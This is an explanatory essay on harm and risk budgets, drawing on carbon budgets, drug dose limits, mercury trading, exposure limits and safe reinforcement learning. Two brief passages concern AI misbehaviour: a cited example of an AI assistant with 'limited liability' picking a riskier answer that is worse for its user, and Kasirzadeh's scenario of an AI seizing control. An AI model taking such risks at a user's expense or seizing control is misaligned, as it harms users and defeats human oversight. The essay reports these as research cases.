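Emitting a tonne of CO2 is, for practical purposes, irreversible. Much of the warming it causes lasts for centuries, and people can remove very little of the gas. Planting forests offsets only around half of the emissions from permanent deforestation, according to the Global Carbon Project. Newer removal methods offset about two million tonnes of a year's fossil emissions, which is less than 30 minutes' worth.

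A budget still works because each tonne adds so little warming. At the IPCC's ratio, one tonne warms the planet by less than half a trillionth of a degree. Even a large coal-fired power station that emits 10 million tonnes a year uses less than a ten-thousandth of the remaining 130 billion tonnes. An operator can take many such steps and still stop before the total becomes intolerable. If one action could warm the planet by a whole degree, no budget for 1.5°C could control it, because the first such action would exceed what is left.

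Irreversibility determines how long a budget must last. Where harm heals, a new budget can start each day or each year. The CO2 budget never refills, so one total has to cover every emission from now on. A learner that does small amounts of permanent damage while it explores also needs one budget for its whole lifetime, with no reset between episodes.

The fifth condition is the one carbon fails most seriously, because the world cannot stop emitting quickly. If emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes a year, they would have to reach zero in just under seven years to stay within a budget of 150 billion tonnes. A 25-year decline would emit about 540 billion tonnes in total. The IPCC estimated that the budget at the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, so a 25-year decline should have begun around then.

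Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". According to UN figures in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, but the measures countries have planned would cut them by at most 8%. CO2 is close to ideal for an aggregate budget, but the budget is still about to fail because nobody has the power to stop the emissions.

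### A lifetime limit on a heart-damaging drug

Doctors use doxorubicin against breast cancer, lymphoma and many other cancers, but it also damages heart muscle, and the damage accumulates over a patient's life. Doctors therefore limit the lifetime dose, usually to between 450 and 550 milligrams per square metre of body surface, or about 400 for patients who have had radiotherapy to the chest.

Swain, Whaley and Ewer (2003), in *Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin*, analysed the records of 630 patients from three trials, 32 of whom developed heart failure. They estimated the share of patients who would develop it by a given total dose. The last column of the table shows each increase in that share divided by the extra dose.

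| Total dose (mg/m²) | Patients with heart failure | Increase per extra 50 mg/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 0.6 percentage points, averaged from zero |
| 550 | 26% | 7.0 percentage points, averaged from 400 |
| 700 | 48% | 7.3 percentage points, averaged from 550 |

Above 400 mg/m², the same amount of drug adds more than ten times as much risk as it does on average below that level. The lifetime limit therefore keeps the patient in the range where extra doses add little risk. It does not imply that doses below the limit are harmless or that they all do equal damage.

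With only 32 cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, particularly at high doses that few patients received. Von Hoff and colleagues (1979), in *Risk Factors for Doxorubicin-Induced Congestive Heart Failure*, studied about 4,000 patients and found much lower rates: 3% at 400 mg/m², 7% at 550 and 18% at 700. Their curve also rises faster than the dose, so both studies support a cut-off, but the best place to set it depends on which study is right.

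The shape of the curve is also a reason not to pool the limit across patients. Suppose a hospital treats 100 people and caps their average dose at 400 mg/m². If everyone receives 400, Swain and colleagues' estimates imply about five cases of heart failure. If half receive 700 and the other half 100, the average is the same, but there would be about 24 cases among those receiving 700 alone. A limit of 400 mg/m² for each patient would rule out the second plan, which the cap on the average allows.

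Even for one patient, the risk depends on more than the total dose. Von Hoff and colleagues found less heart failure among patients given smaller weekly doses than among those given larger doses every three weeks. Swain and colleagues found that, above a total of 400 mg/m², patients over 65 developed heart failure more often than younger ones. A lifetime limit also does not determine how much of the drug is safe to give in a single day.

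The limit is workable because doctors know the dose before they give it. A common dose is 60 mg/m², so a limit of 550 mg/m² allows nine doses with 10 mg/m² to spare. A tenth dose would exceed the limit, so the doctor can withhold it. When the amount an action adds to the total is known in advance, even large additions need not exceed the limit. A learner that discovers the harm only after acting does not have this protection.

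Waiting for signs of damage would be much less reliable. Swain and colleagues found that in more than half of the patients who developed heart failure, the heart's measured pumping capacity had fallen by less than 30% during the trial. Damage can also appear years after treatment ends. Doctors therefore use the dose as a proxy for the harm, because they can measure it exactly and early. This works only because they already know from earlier patients how dose and heart failure are related.

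### Mercury and the lake beside the power station

In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Air Mercury Rule, which set a national cap on mercury from coal-fired power stations and let their owners trade allowances. The cap was meant to cut emissions from about 48 tons a year to 38 tons starting in 2010 and 15 tons starting in 2018. A station that could cut emissions cheaply could cut more than required and sell its spare allowances to one that could not.

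Trading of this kind suits CO2 because a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The location of mercury emissions matters because, although some mercury travels around the world, some chemical forms fall on land or water near the chimney. Microbes in lakes and wetlands turn mercury into methylmercury, which becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. People absorb it when they eat fish, and it can harm their children's developing brains.

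Suppose two power stations each emit 100 kilograms of mercury a year, and each is beside a lake whose fish stay safe to eat as long as the station emits no more than 60. A regional cap of 100 allows each station to emit 50, which keeps the fish in both lakes safe. But it also allows one station to emit nothing and the other to keep emitting 100, which leaves the fish in the second station's lake unsafe.

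Several states and environmental groups objected to the rule because they feared such hot spots. The EPA replied that much of the mercury reaching American soil came from other sources, including other countries. It also argued that trading would tend to reduce emissions where they were highest, because the largest emitters could cut them most cheaply.

Later field studies supported the worry about local fallout. Keeler and colleagues (2006), in *Sources of Mercury Wet Deposition in Eastern Ohio, USA*, attributed about 70% of the mercury in rain at one site near many coal-fired stations to coal burning. Evers and colleagues (2007), in *Biological Mercury Hotspots in the Northeastern United States and Southeastern Canada*, identified five areas with high mercury concentrations in fish or wildlife. Changing reservoir levels and lake chemistry contributed to these hotspots, along with power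 stations.

None of this proves that trading would have made any lake worse, and a cut of more than two-thirds in the national total would probably have helped most places. But the EPA's argument was about what trading would tend to do, and that tendency would not protect people who fish near a power station whose owner buys allowances instead of filters. A federal court struck down the rule in 2008 because the EPA had not followed the legal procedure for exempting power stations from stricter controls, so the court never settled the dispute over hot spots. The EPA's replacement rule set limits for individual plants.

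### Separate budgets and their costs

The usual fix is to split the budget into smaller ones, each covering only harms that are interchangeable. Doxorubicin has a separate limit for each patient, and mercury could have one for each lake or the area around each plant. Regulators have also combined trading with local restrictions. Power stations in the American market for sulphur dioxide allowances, which began in 1995 to reduce acid rain, still had to meet local air-quality standards. RECLAIM, a market for air pollution around Los Angeles, divided the region into coastal and inland zones. Because the wind carries pollution inland, coastal plants could buy new credits only from other coastal plants.

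Separate budgets cost more to meet. Suppose one of the two power stations can remove mercury for $1,000 a kilogram and the other for $3,000. Under a regional cap, the cheaper station removes all its 100 kilograms, at a cost of $100,000. If each station has a budget of 50 kilograms, both must remove 50, which costs $50,000 at one and $150,000 at the other, twice as much in total. The stations remove the same amount of mercury either way, but the extra $100,000 protects the second lake.

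Splitting the budget is not always worth the extra cost. If both lakes would be safe with 100 kilograms, splitting it would double the cost for no benefit. Regulators therefore need to know how each place responds to the pollutant, which requires more measurement than setting a total does. They may also leave some budgets unused while others run out.

Splitting a budget also makes learning harder, because each mistake uses up a larger share of a smaller budget. Suppose the designer splits a budget of 1,000 worst-case rounds equally among 100 towns, and the learner starts afresh in each one. With ten actions to choose from, a town's budget of ten rounds is too small for the knapsack bound to guarantee any reward. If the towns respond alike, the learner can recover much of the loss by applying what it learns in one town to the others, while keeping their harm budgets separate.

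Dividing the budget also stops helping once a single action can use up a whole share. If a town's share allows ten small injuries, one death would exceed it, and one fatal mistake would exceed a single person's share. Separate budgets can prevent harmless actions in one place from offsetting harm in another, but they cannot split one large harm into many small ones.

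## Harms complete in a single event

When an experimental drug kills a patient, the harm is large and permanent, and no later success compensates the person who died. If the regulator then closes the trial, the doctors also learn nothing more from it. Each of these features can occur without the others, and they affect a harm budget differently, though people often treat them as one.

| Property | A case with little of the others | Effect on a harm budget |
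|---|---|---|
| Severity | Fire destroys a fully insured $5 million warehouse whose owner had set a loss budget of $50,000 | One event exceeds the budget a hundredfold before anyone can stop |
| Irreversibility | A polishing robot permanently scratches one lens out of 10,000 | The budget works, as long as it never refills |
| No compensation for the victim | A patient has an hour of nausea from a drug that helps only other people | The budget works for each patient, but not for all patients together |
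| End of learning or action | A cheap probe falls into a crater and loses contact | The budget is almost untouched, but the experiment is over |

A harm budget fails when a single event can exceed the cap. A budget works by stopping the activity as the recorded total nears the cap, and an event larger than the cap leaves no time to stop. A budget can still work for permanent harms when each event is small, as with carbon dioxide emissions. A catastrophe is an irreversible harm so large that one occurrence exceeds any total people would accept, and its size, rather than its irreversibility, makes a budget useless.

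Advance knowledge can prevent only some harms. A doctor can withhold a dose that would take a patient over the lifetime limit, and an operator can refuse an action they know will cause a catastrophe. But an operator may be unable to tell whether an action will cause a catastrophe without taking it.

### Why budget algorithms need small costs

In the knapsack model of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, the total can overshoot the budget $B$ by at most one unit, because no round costs more than that. If a round can cost as much as $M$, the same reasoning gives

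$$\text{final total} \le B + M$$

With a budget of 25 and a possible event of 1,000, the final total can reach 1,025, or 41 times the budget.

Changing the units doesn't help, because dividing every cost by 1,000 brings the worst round's cost back to 1 but also shrinks the budget to 0.025. With two arms, the bound on the share of reward lost is then around $\sqrt{2/0.025} \approx 9$, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

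When a single event can do great harm, the budget's effect also depends on whether the rule halts the learner after it exceeds the budget or bars any action that could exceed it. If the budget is 25 units of harm and one event could cause 1,000, the halting rule lets the learner take the dangerous action and stops it afterwards. The barring rule excludes every action with any chance of causing the event, starting in the first round. It prevents the event only because it has become a per-event limit, and the size of the remaining budget hardly matters.

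### A small chance in every episode

A limit on expected cost has a different weakness in that it can let the event recur indefinitely. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies learners whose expected cost is limited to 25 per episode. A policy can meet that limit even if one episode in ten has a cost of 100.

Now suppose the only possible harm is a single event that costs 1,000. If it happens with probability $p$ in each episode, the limit requires

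$$1{,}000 \times p \le 25, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 0.025$$

The policy may therefore run a 2.5% chance of the event every time. Over 100 independent episodes, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - (1-0.025)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

By the 28th episode, the event is more likely than not to have happened, yet the policy has met the limit throughout.

Tightening the limit to make the harm less likely would usually restrict minor damage too, because the same limit covers both. Keeping the chance of the harm over 100 episodes to 1% requires a chance of about 0.01% in each, which corresponds to an expected cost of 0.1. A robot that causes 20 units of scratches and dents per episode is well within the original limit of 25, but its damage is 200 times the new limit.

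The designer could instead keep the limit at 25 and raise the cost of the event to 250,000, which also allows a 0.01% chance of the event. That cost would no longer measure how bad the event is, because the designer would have calculated it from an acceptable probability. An infinite cost would rule out every action with any chance of causing the event.

*SteinGate* (2026) applies a function to each episode's total cost before averaging, so that the constraint can give the most weight to the worst episodes. If the function rises from 0 to 1 as the cost passes a danger level, the constraint approximately limits the chance of passing that level. Large harms and small ones can then have separate limits.

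### When ruin ends the experiment

The theory of regret in ordinary bandits relies on the learner surviving its mistakes. Early losses matter less and less as the learner uses what it has learned over many later rounds. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study what happens when losses can end the process. The learner starts with a reserve $B$, and each round adds a reward between −1 and 1:

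$$B_t = B_{t-1} + X_t$$

If the reserve falls to zero or below, the learner is ruined and earns nothing in the remaining rounds, like an investor who runs out of money.

Suppose a "bold" arm gains one unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4. It gains 0.2 per round on average, but a learner who starts with five units and always plays it has a chance of eventual ruin of

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^5 \approx 13\%$$

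Ruin usually comes early, so the learner loses nearly all the later rewards. The expected loss from ruin is about 13% of 2,000 units, or 260, over 10,000 rounds, and about 2,600 over 100,000 rounds. Running the experiment longer doesn't make the loss proportionally smaller, because ruin also forfeits the rewards from the added rounds.

Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy the learner follows, there are arms for which another policy would earn more by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. If one arm is safe and another ruinous, but the learner can't tell which is which, any way of starting risks choosing the ruinous one. The learner may be ruined before the evidence is clear. Ordinary regret theory's guarantee that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero therefore doesn't hold here.

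They settle for a weaker goal called Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every problem and better on some. The best behaviour also changes with the reserve. Suppose a "steady" arm gains one unit with probability 0.1, loses one with probability 0.01 and otherwise does nothing. Its average gain is only 0.09, but with a reserve of five units its chance of ruin is 1 in 100,000. With 50 units, the bold arm's chance of ruin is about two in a billion, so someone who knew both arms would play the steady arm first and switch to the bold one after building up a reserve.

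To find such arms, Riou and colleagues' algorithm divides the starting reserve among the arms and stops playing any arm that has used up its share. When total winnings reach a new level, it explores again with larger shares. Each loss in their model is at most one unit, so a reserve of five allows some learning before ruin. The algorithm cannot divide a reserve this way if the first loss can be fatal.

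Ruin can also encourage recklessness. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, describe an agent with "limited liability": it can't lose more than its remaining balance, even if its human owner can. In their example, an AI assistant loses the conversation if the user's satisfaction, currently 10 units, runs out. It has one answer left and two main options:

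| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

To the agent, −20 and −100 both count as −10, because either ends the conversation. So it picks the extreme answer, which is worse for the user. With more rounds left, the agent could also lose future rewards, which can make it more cautious than its owner would like. A harm budget that only halts the agent creates the same incentive to ignore the size of a loss when the budget is nearly spent. The designer has to count the full loss in the agent's objective, including losses to other people after the agent stops.

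### One person's safety does not repay another's injury

Riou and colleagues' other example is a trial of two medicines, which stops if the sum of its good and bad results falls below a threshold set by an ethics committee. Each cure raises the sum, so a run of cures allows the trial to continue through more injuries. But an injured patient gets nothing from the earlier cures. Offsetting losses with gains makes sense with money because the same investor receives both.

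John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) make the general form of this argument against adding up welfare across people. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person feels the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to society as a whole and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick argued that no larger being suffers one person's loss and enjoys another's gain.

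If a learner affects a new person in each round, the argument rules out carrying over unused harm allowance from one round to the next, because one person's good luck doesn't make it permissible to harm another. The argument still allows counting injuries in order to reduce them, since two injuries are worse than one, and someone who can rescue either five people or one has a reason to rescue the five.

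*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) applies a safety limit to each round of a bandit problem in which every round serves a different person. The system must offer each person a choice with an expected value of at least 0, the value of a known safe option. It calculates that expected value from everything it knows at the time, including its initial beliefs about each arm.

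This still allows exploration, because the system may choose at random between arms. Suppose one untried arm has an expected value of 2 and another of −1. A lottery that gives the better one with probability 1/3 and the worse one with probability 2/3 has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) = 0$$

so it meets the limit. The worse-looking arm may turn out to be excellent, and the lottery lets the system find out. If the system has already found an arm with a positive value, it can mix that arm with each unexplored one until it has tried them all.

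The person who runs the risk here also has the chance of the benefit, so one person's gain doesn't have to offset another's risk. But the limit applies to each person's prospects, not to the outcome. Two people in three get the arm the system expects to be harmful. That may be fair when the harm is a poor restaurant recommendation. If the arm could kill, having had a chance of a good result does little to make up for a person's death, and the argument about separate persons doesn't settle how large a chance of death anyone may accept.

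### Road deaths as totals

Governments manage road deaths partly as totals, even though death is irreversible and nobody can compensate the victim. The World Health Organization estimated that crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021, and the United Nations aims to halve road deaths by 2030. This approach seems to contradict the claim that deaths must have per-event limits.

A yearly total works for a road authority because a single crash, however catastrophic for its victim, is small compared with the country's toll. The authority continues to operate after the crash and can learn from it. If several people die at the same junction, engineers can install a roundabout. The total helps the authority compare years and decide where to spend money.

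Authorities also add up small changes in risk before anyone knows who will die. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one expected death at $13.7 million for 2024. A barrier that reduces the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million drivers would prevent ten expected deaths, a benefit worth $137 million, or $137 per driver. Adding up risks this way is easier to defend than trading a known person's life for other people's convenience, because the drivers who pay for the barrier also share its protection.

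A government that sets a target of fewer than 600,000 road deaths does not permit anyone to cause one. Speed limits, brake tests and alcohol limits apply to each driver or vehicle, so a driver must stay within the alcohol limit even in a month when the country has few crashes. The total number of deaths shows how well these rules work together.

Traffic through a village may shorten journeys for commuters while making the road more dangerous for children who don't commute. The national total of road deaths could fall even as the danger in the village rises, so the village needs its own protection. A total can still guide road safety policy, even though each death is a complete harm, but having fewer deaths than the limit in one period does not justify allowing more later.

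### Exposures that need both limits

A single hazard can cause slow damage that depends on total exposure and sudden damage that depends on peak exposure. Long exposure to low levels of hydrogen sulphide, a gas found in sewers and oil wells, can irritate the eyes and damage the lining of the nose. At high concentrations, the gas stops cells from using oxygen and can shut down breathing within minutes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive limits workers' average exposure to 5 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours and 10 ppm over any 15 minutes.

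The eight-hour average alone would permit dangerous peaks. Eight hours at 5 ppm is 480 × 5 = 2,400 ppm-minutes. A worker who breathes 1,000 ppm for 2.4 minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift has the same average. To estimate the effects of major gas leaks, HSE multiplies the time by the fourth power of the concentration:

$$5^4 \times 480 = 3 \times 10^5, \qquad 1{,}000^4 \times 2.4 = 2.4 \times 10^{12}$$

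By this measure, the burst is eight million times as dangerous as the steady exposure. It exceeds $2 \times 10^{12}$, the level at which HSE expects severe distress in almost everyone and possibly death among the most vulnerable. The body can break down small amounts of the gas as they arrive, but a burst delivers the gas faster than the body can break it down.

The 15-minute limit is also an average, but over a much shorter period. Some substances have a ceiling as well, which exposure should not exceed at any time. For carbon monoxide, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends an average of no more than 35 ppm over the working day and a ceiling of 200 ppm. The gas attaches to haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, and takes hours to leave. The average limits gradual build-up, while the ceiling prevents a short burst from raising the level in the blood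 faster than the body can clear it.

Radiation limits follow a similar pattern over years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker may therefore receive 100 mSv over five years, but not all in one year. The European Union and Britain normally apply the 20 mSv limit to every year, while the United States allows 50 mSv a year with no five-year average.

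The five-year average mainly limits the risk of cancer. For radiation protection, the ICRP assumes that this added risk is proportional to the dose, with no safe threshold, so the total dose is the natural quantity to limit. The ICRP estimates about 4% harm per 1,000 mSv for adult workers, so 100 mSv adds about 0.4%. The assumption is still disputed at low doses, and a US executive order of May 2025 directed the country's nuclear regulator to reconsider it.

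A high dose in a short time also does a different kind of damage, because it kills cells faster than the tissue can replace them. Radiation sickness starts at roughly 1,000 mSv, so the yearly maximum of 50 mSv leaves a wide margin and is not a threshold for sudden harm. Slower exposure also gives cells more time to repair damage that could lead to cancer.

For the skin, the ICRP recommends a separate limit of 500 mSv a year, averaged over any one square centimetre. Averaging over such a small area prevents low doses elsewhere on the skin from offsetting a dose high enough to burn one finger.

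### Catastrophes made of harmless steps

A per-event limit can also fail to prevent a catastrophe. A shallow lake may take in phosphorus from farms for years and stay clear, then turn murky once algae shade out the plants on its bed. The water usually clears only after phosphorus falls well below the level at which it turned. Suppose the lake turns at 800 kilograms and 1,000 farms each release one kilogram. A limit of two kilograms per farm permits every release, but together they turn the lake murky. A limit of 600 kilograms on their total would have prevented this.

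The right limit therefore depends on how much harm a single action can add, rather than on the size of the final disaster. When each contribution is small and someone measures the sum, a limit on the total works, even if crossing the threshold would be catastrophic. The cap has to be well below the threshold, because near it a single kilogram added to the first 700 can cause the disaster.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a highly capable AI system seizing control from people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic instability. Society can survive each one, but together they weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse.

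These harms are harder to add up than phosphorus because they have no common unit and can make each other worse. A city may cope with either a week-long power cut or widespread distrust of official instructions alone, but both together could be far more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects. Separate budgets don't account for this interaction, so the acceptable level of one harm would have to fall as the other rises.

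Gradual harm leaves more time to notice and respond than a sudden takeover does. Kasirzadeh's account describes a scenario without measuring a threshold, and nobody knows how much disruption would be too much. But if a threshold exists, checking that each action is harmless on its own would not keep society below it.

### Learning from error

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) objected to any rule that forbids a trial unless someone can guarantee it will do no harm. He argued that "without error there is no learning". Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and people make them safer by finding faults in use. Requiring proof of safety would have stopped the steam engine. It would also be extremely expensive, because someone can always propose another way for things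 to go wrong.

He added that doing nothing has risks too. If people reject a new energy source, they keep the hazards of the old ones and may pay more for power, which hurts the poor most. He preferred to guard against the most likely or most dangerous failures, spread the remaining risk across different technologies and keep enough resources to respond to surprises.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) reviews Wildavsky's later book *Searching for Safety* and accepts much of this argument, but makes two criticisms that matter for exploration. He argues that Wildavsky concentrates on total benefits and harms and says little about who bears them, though some people may be harmed by others' experiments without sharing the gains. He also argues that Wildavsky underrates learning that doesn't require accidents, such as basic science and careful monitoring of existing hazards. A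 rule against a dangerous trial still allows people to study the danger in these ways.

Wildavsky's method depends on errors being small. Short quotes his advice to "sample the unknown in small doses", and his theory is that a system stays safe as a whole by letting its parts take risks. This works if a failed part leaves the rest intact. When one company's boiler explodes, other engineers can examine the wreckage and build a better one, but nobody would be left to learn from an error that killed everyone.

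Wildavsky had already allowed for such cases in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978), where he and Weiner wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. His objection to banning trials is therefore strong when a trial could cause nausea, a broken robot or a financial loss, but weak when it could end all further trials.

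Forbidding a trial that could cause a catastrophe is not always the safer choice. Suppose an existing hazard has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A single trial has a 0.5% chance of causing the same catastrophe, and if it doesn't, it removes the hazard for good. Without the trial, the cumulative chance of catastrophe passes 0.5% after just over five years and reaches about 4.9% after 50. A ban on every potentially catastrophic trial would therefore leave people with nearly ten times the risk over those 50 years.

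## Limiting the total probability of a catastrophe

A single catastrophe would cause more harm than people would accept in total, so a harm budget cannot allow even one. People can still add up the chances of a catastrophe without deciding how many are tolerable, as in the comparison between a trial with a 0.5% chance of disaster and a hazard with a 0.1% chance each year. A risk budget caps this total probability, for example at 1% over 50 years.

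A risk budget limits the total probability of a catastrophe rather than the amount of harm. An operator who uses up a 1% budget will usually have caused no catastrophe, though an unlucky one may cause it after using a tenth of the budget. A meter can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no instrument shows how much of a risk budget has been used. Before each action, the operator therefore has to subtract a risk charge, which is an upper bound on the action's probability of causing a catastrophe. The budget limits the total probability only if each charge is at least as high as the true probability, which is hard to ensure for an action nobody has tried.

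### Why a cap on each action is not enough

Suppose a rule forbids any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. A system that takes one action a minute reaches 10,000 actions in a week. If every action is exactly at the cap and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that week is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

The system has obeyed the rule every time.

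When each of 10,000 actions has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total probability depends on how the risks are related. If one hidden flaw makes either all the actions catastrophic or none of them, the total is still 0.01%. But if one of a plant's 10,000 valves will cause an explosion when it opens, and nobody knows which, each valve has a 0.01% chance of being the bad one, and opening all of them makes an explosion certain. A cap of 0.01% per action therefore allows a total anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

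Engineers who plan the movements of robots and vehicles can limit the chance of a collision at each moment or over the whole mission. In *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, Wang and Gros (2021) prefer the mission-wide limit because it directly controls the risk of running the mission, although it is harder to compute.

### Adding up the risks

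Let $p_i$ be the probability that action $i$ causes the catastrophe, and let $N$ be the number of actions that cause it. The average of $N$ is the sum of the $p_i$, whether or not the risks are related. Whenever the catastrophe happens, $N$ is at least 1, so the probability that it happens cannot exceed the average of $N$:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots$$

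This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. An operator whose charges add up to at most 1% has at most a 1% chance of ever causing the catastrophe, however the risks are related. The valves show that no smaller bound would hold in every case, since their risks add up to exactly 100%.

For independent risks, the exact answer comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each action:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots$$

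The union bound and the product formula nearly agree when the total probability is small. For 10,000 independent actions, each with a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the union bound gives 1% and the product formula gives 0.995%. If each action's chance is 1 in 10,000, they give 100% and 63%.

Over an unlimited number of actions, the sum decides whether permanent survival is possible. Assume the risks are independent and each is below 1. Because $1-p \le e^{-p}$, the chance of surviving every action satisfies

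$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots \le e^{-(p_1+p_2+\dots)}$$

If the sum grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, so catastrophe is certain in the long run. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than 1/2, so by the union bound the chance of surviving everything after that point is more than 1/2. The chance of surviving the finite number of earlier actions is also above zero, so the product of the two, which is the chance of never having a catastrophe, is above zero.

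If the risks of different actions are independent, a system can run for ever with a total probability of catastrophe below 100% only if those risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on meet this condition, and the chance of surviving for ever is 1/2. If the risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving $n$ actions is $1/(n+1)$, which falls to zero. A system whose risk per action never drops below some fixed amount will also eventually exceed any budget below 100%. For example, if each action counts as a risk of at least 1 in a million, a budget of 1% allows at most 10,000 actions.

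### Splitting a budget of 1%

When the number of actions is known, the simplest plan is to divide the budget equally among them. A 1% budget over 10,000 actions allows each one a risk of 1 in a million, a hundred times stricter than the cap of 1 in 10,000. Wang and Gros derive the same split from the union bound and show that the limit on each step tightens quickly as a mission gets longer, until it almost bans risk altogether.

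They also explain why this is often stricter than necessary. A vehicle that strays into an unsafe area will probably still be there at the next step, but the union bound counts both steps separately. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) also criticises planners that give every step the same allowance. Suppose a robot has a total risk limit of 1%. It crosses open ground in 99 steps, each with a risk of 1 in 10 million, and passes through a narrow gap in one step with a risk of 0.5%. An equal split allows 0.01% per step, which rules out the gap. The whole route has a risk of about 0.501%, so a planner that can divide the 1% unequally can use the route.

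For an unlimited horizon, the allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One way is to spend half of what remains each time: 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on. Another allows action $k$ a risk of

$$\frac{1\%}{k(k+1)} = 1\% \times \left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

When the operator adds these up, each subtracted term cancels the next added one, so the total approaches 1% and never passes it.

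| Action | Equal split over 10,000 actions | Half of what remains | $1\%/(k(k+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10th | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100th | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10³² | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000th | 1 in 1 million | practically zero | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 10,001st | nothing left | practically zero | about 1 in 10 billion |

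Halving the allowance with each action soon makes it smaller than the risk of any real action. The slower schedule is more useful, but it still requires the 10,000th action to be about 50 million times as safe as the first. This is plausible for a learner that keeps finding safer ways to act. If the risk per action can't fall below some minimum, the operator has to choose a finite period and stop at the end of it.

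### When a limit on expected cost is already a risk budget

The cap on expected total cost from constrained reinforcement learning can also limit the total probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the expected total is the probability of a catastrophe, provided that a run can have only one. Ayton and Williams (2018) use this in *Vulcan* for runs that end at the first failure, such as a submarine's mission in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, where a collision would end the mission. A cap of 0.01 then limits the probability of failure during the run to 1%. If a run can continue after a failure and fail again, the expected total counts every failure. By the union bound, the cap still keeps the probability of any failure to at most 1%, but it is stricter than necessary.

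*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* objects that such constraints limit only expected costs and cannot guarantee a strict limit on probability. This objection is fair when the total also includes ordinary damage, but not when only a catastrophe has a cost.

The cap has to be far below 1, but common benchmark limits are much higher. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, popularised a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, where each step inside a hazardous area typically adds 1 to the total. If that 1 instead stood for a catastrophe that ended the episode, the total could never exceed 1, and a policy that failed every time would meet the limit. A 1% risk budget would need a limit of 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller. The robot recovers from the benchmark's mishaps, so a limit of 25 may be sensible there, but meeting it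 is little evidence that a method can keep to 0.01.

Discounting can also make the cap ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that is certain to cause one at that step still meets a cap of 0.01.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much protection survives discounting. They want a robot to stay within a set of safe states for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an episode of $n$ steps, they give each unsafe step a cost of $1-\delta/n$ and each safe step a cost of $-\delta/n$, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this means that the average number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The chance of any unsafe step is then also at most $\delta$, a result that Mestres and colleagues credit to earlier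 work from 2023. With a discount factor $\gamma$, they prove that

$$P(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \delta \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{-k}$$

Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so each episode has 500 steps. With a $\delta$ of 1%, the bound is 1.3% for a discount factor of 0.999 and about 30% for 0.99. A designer can restore the 1% guarantee by dividing the allowance $\delta/n$ by the ratio of the bound to $\delta$.

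Mestres and colleagues stress that a cumulative limit can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to it. For example, a robot might have a 0.5% chance of falling and spend 50 steps on the ground if it falls. Its average number of unsafe steps is 0.25, which is 25 times the cap of 0.01, so the cumulative limit would rule out its policy even though its chance of falling is well within the acceptable 1%.

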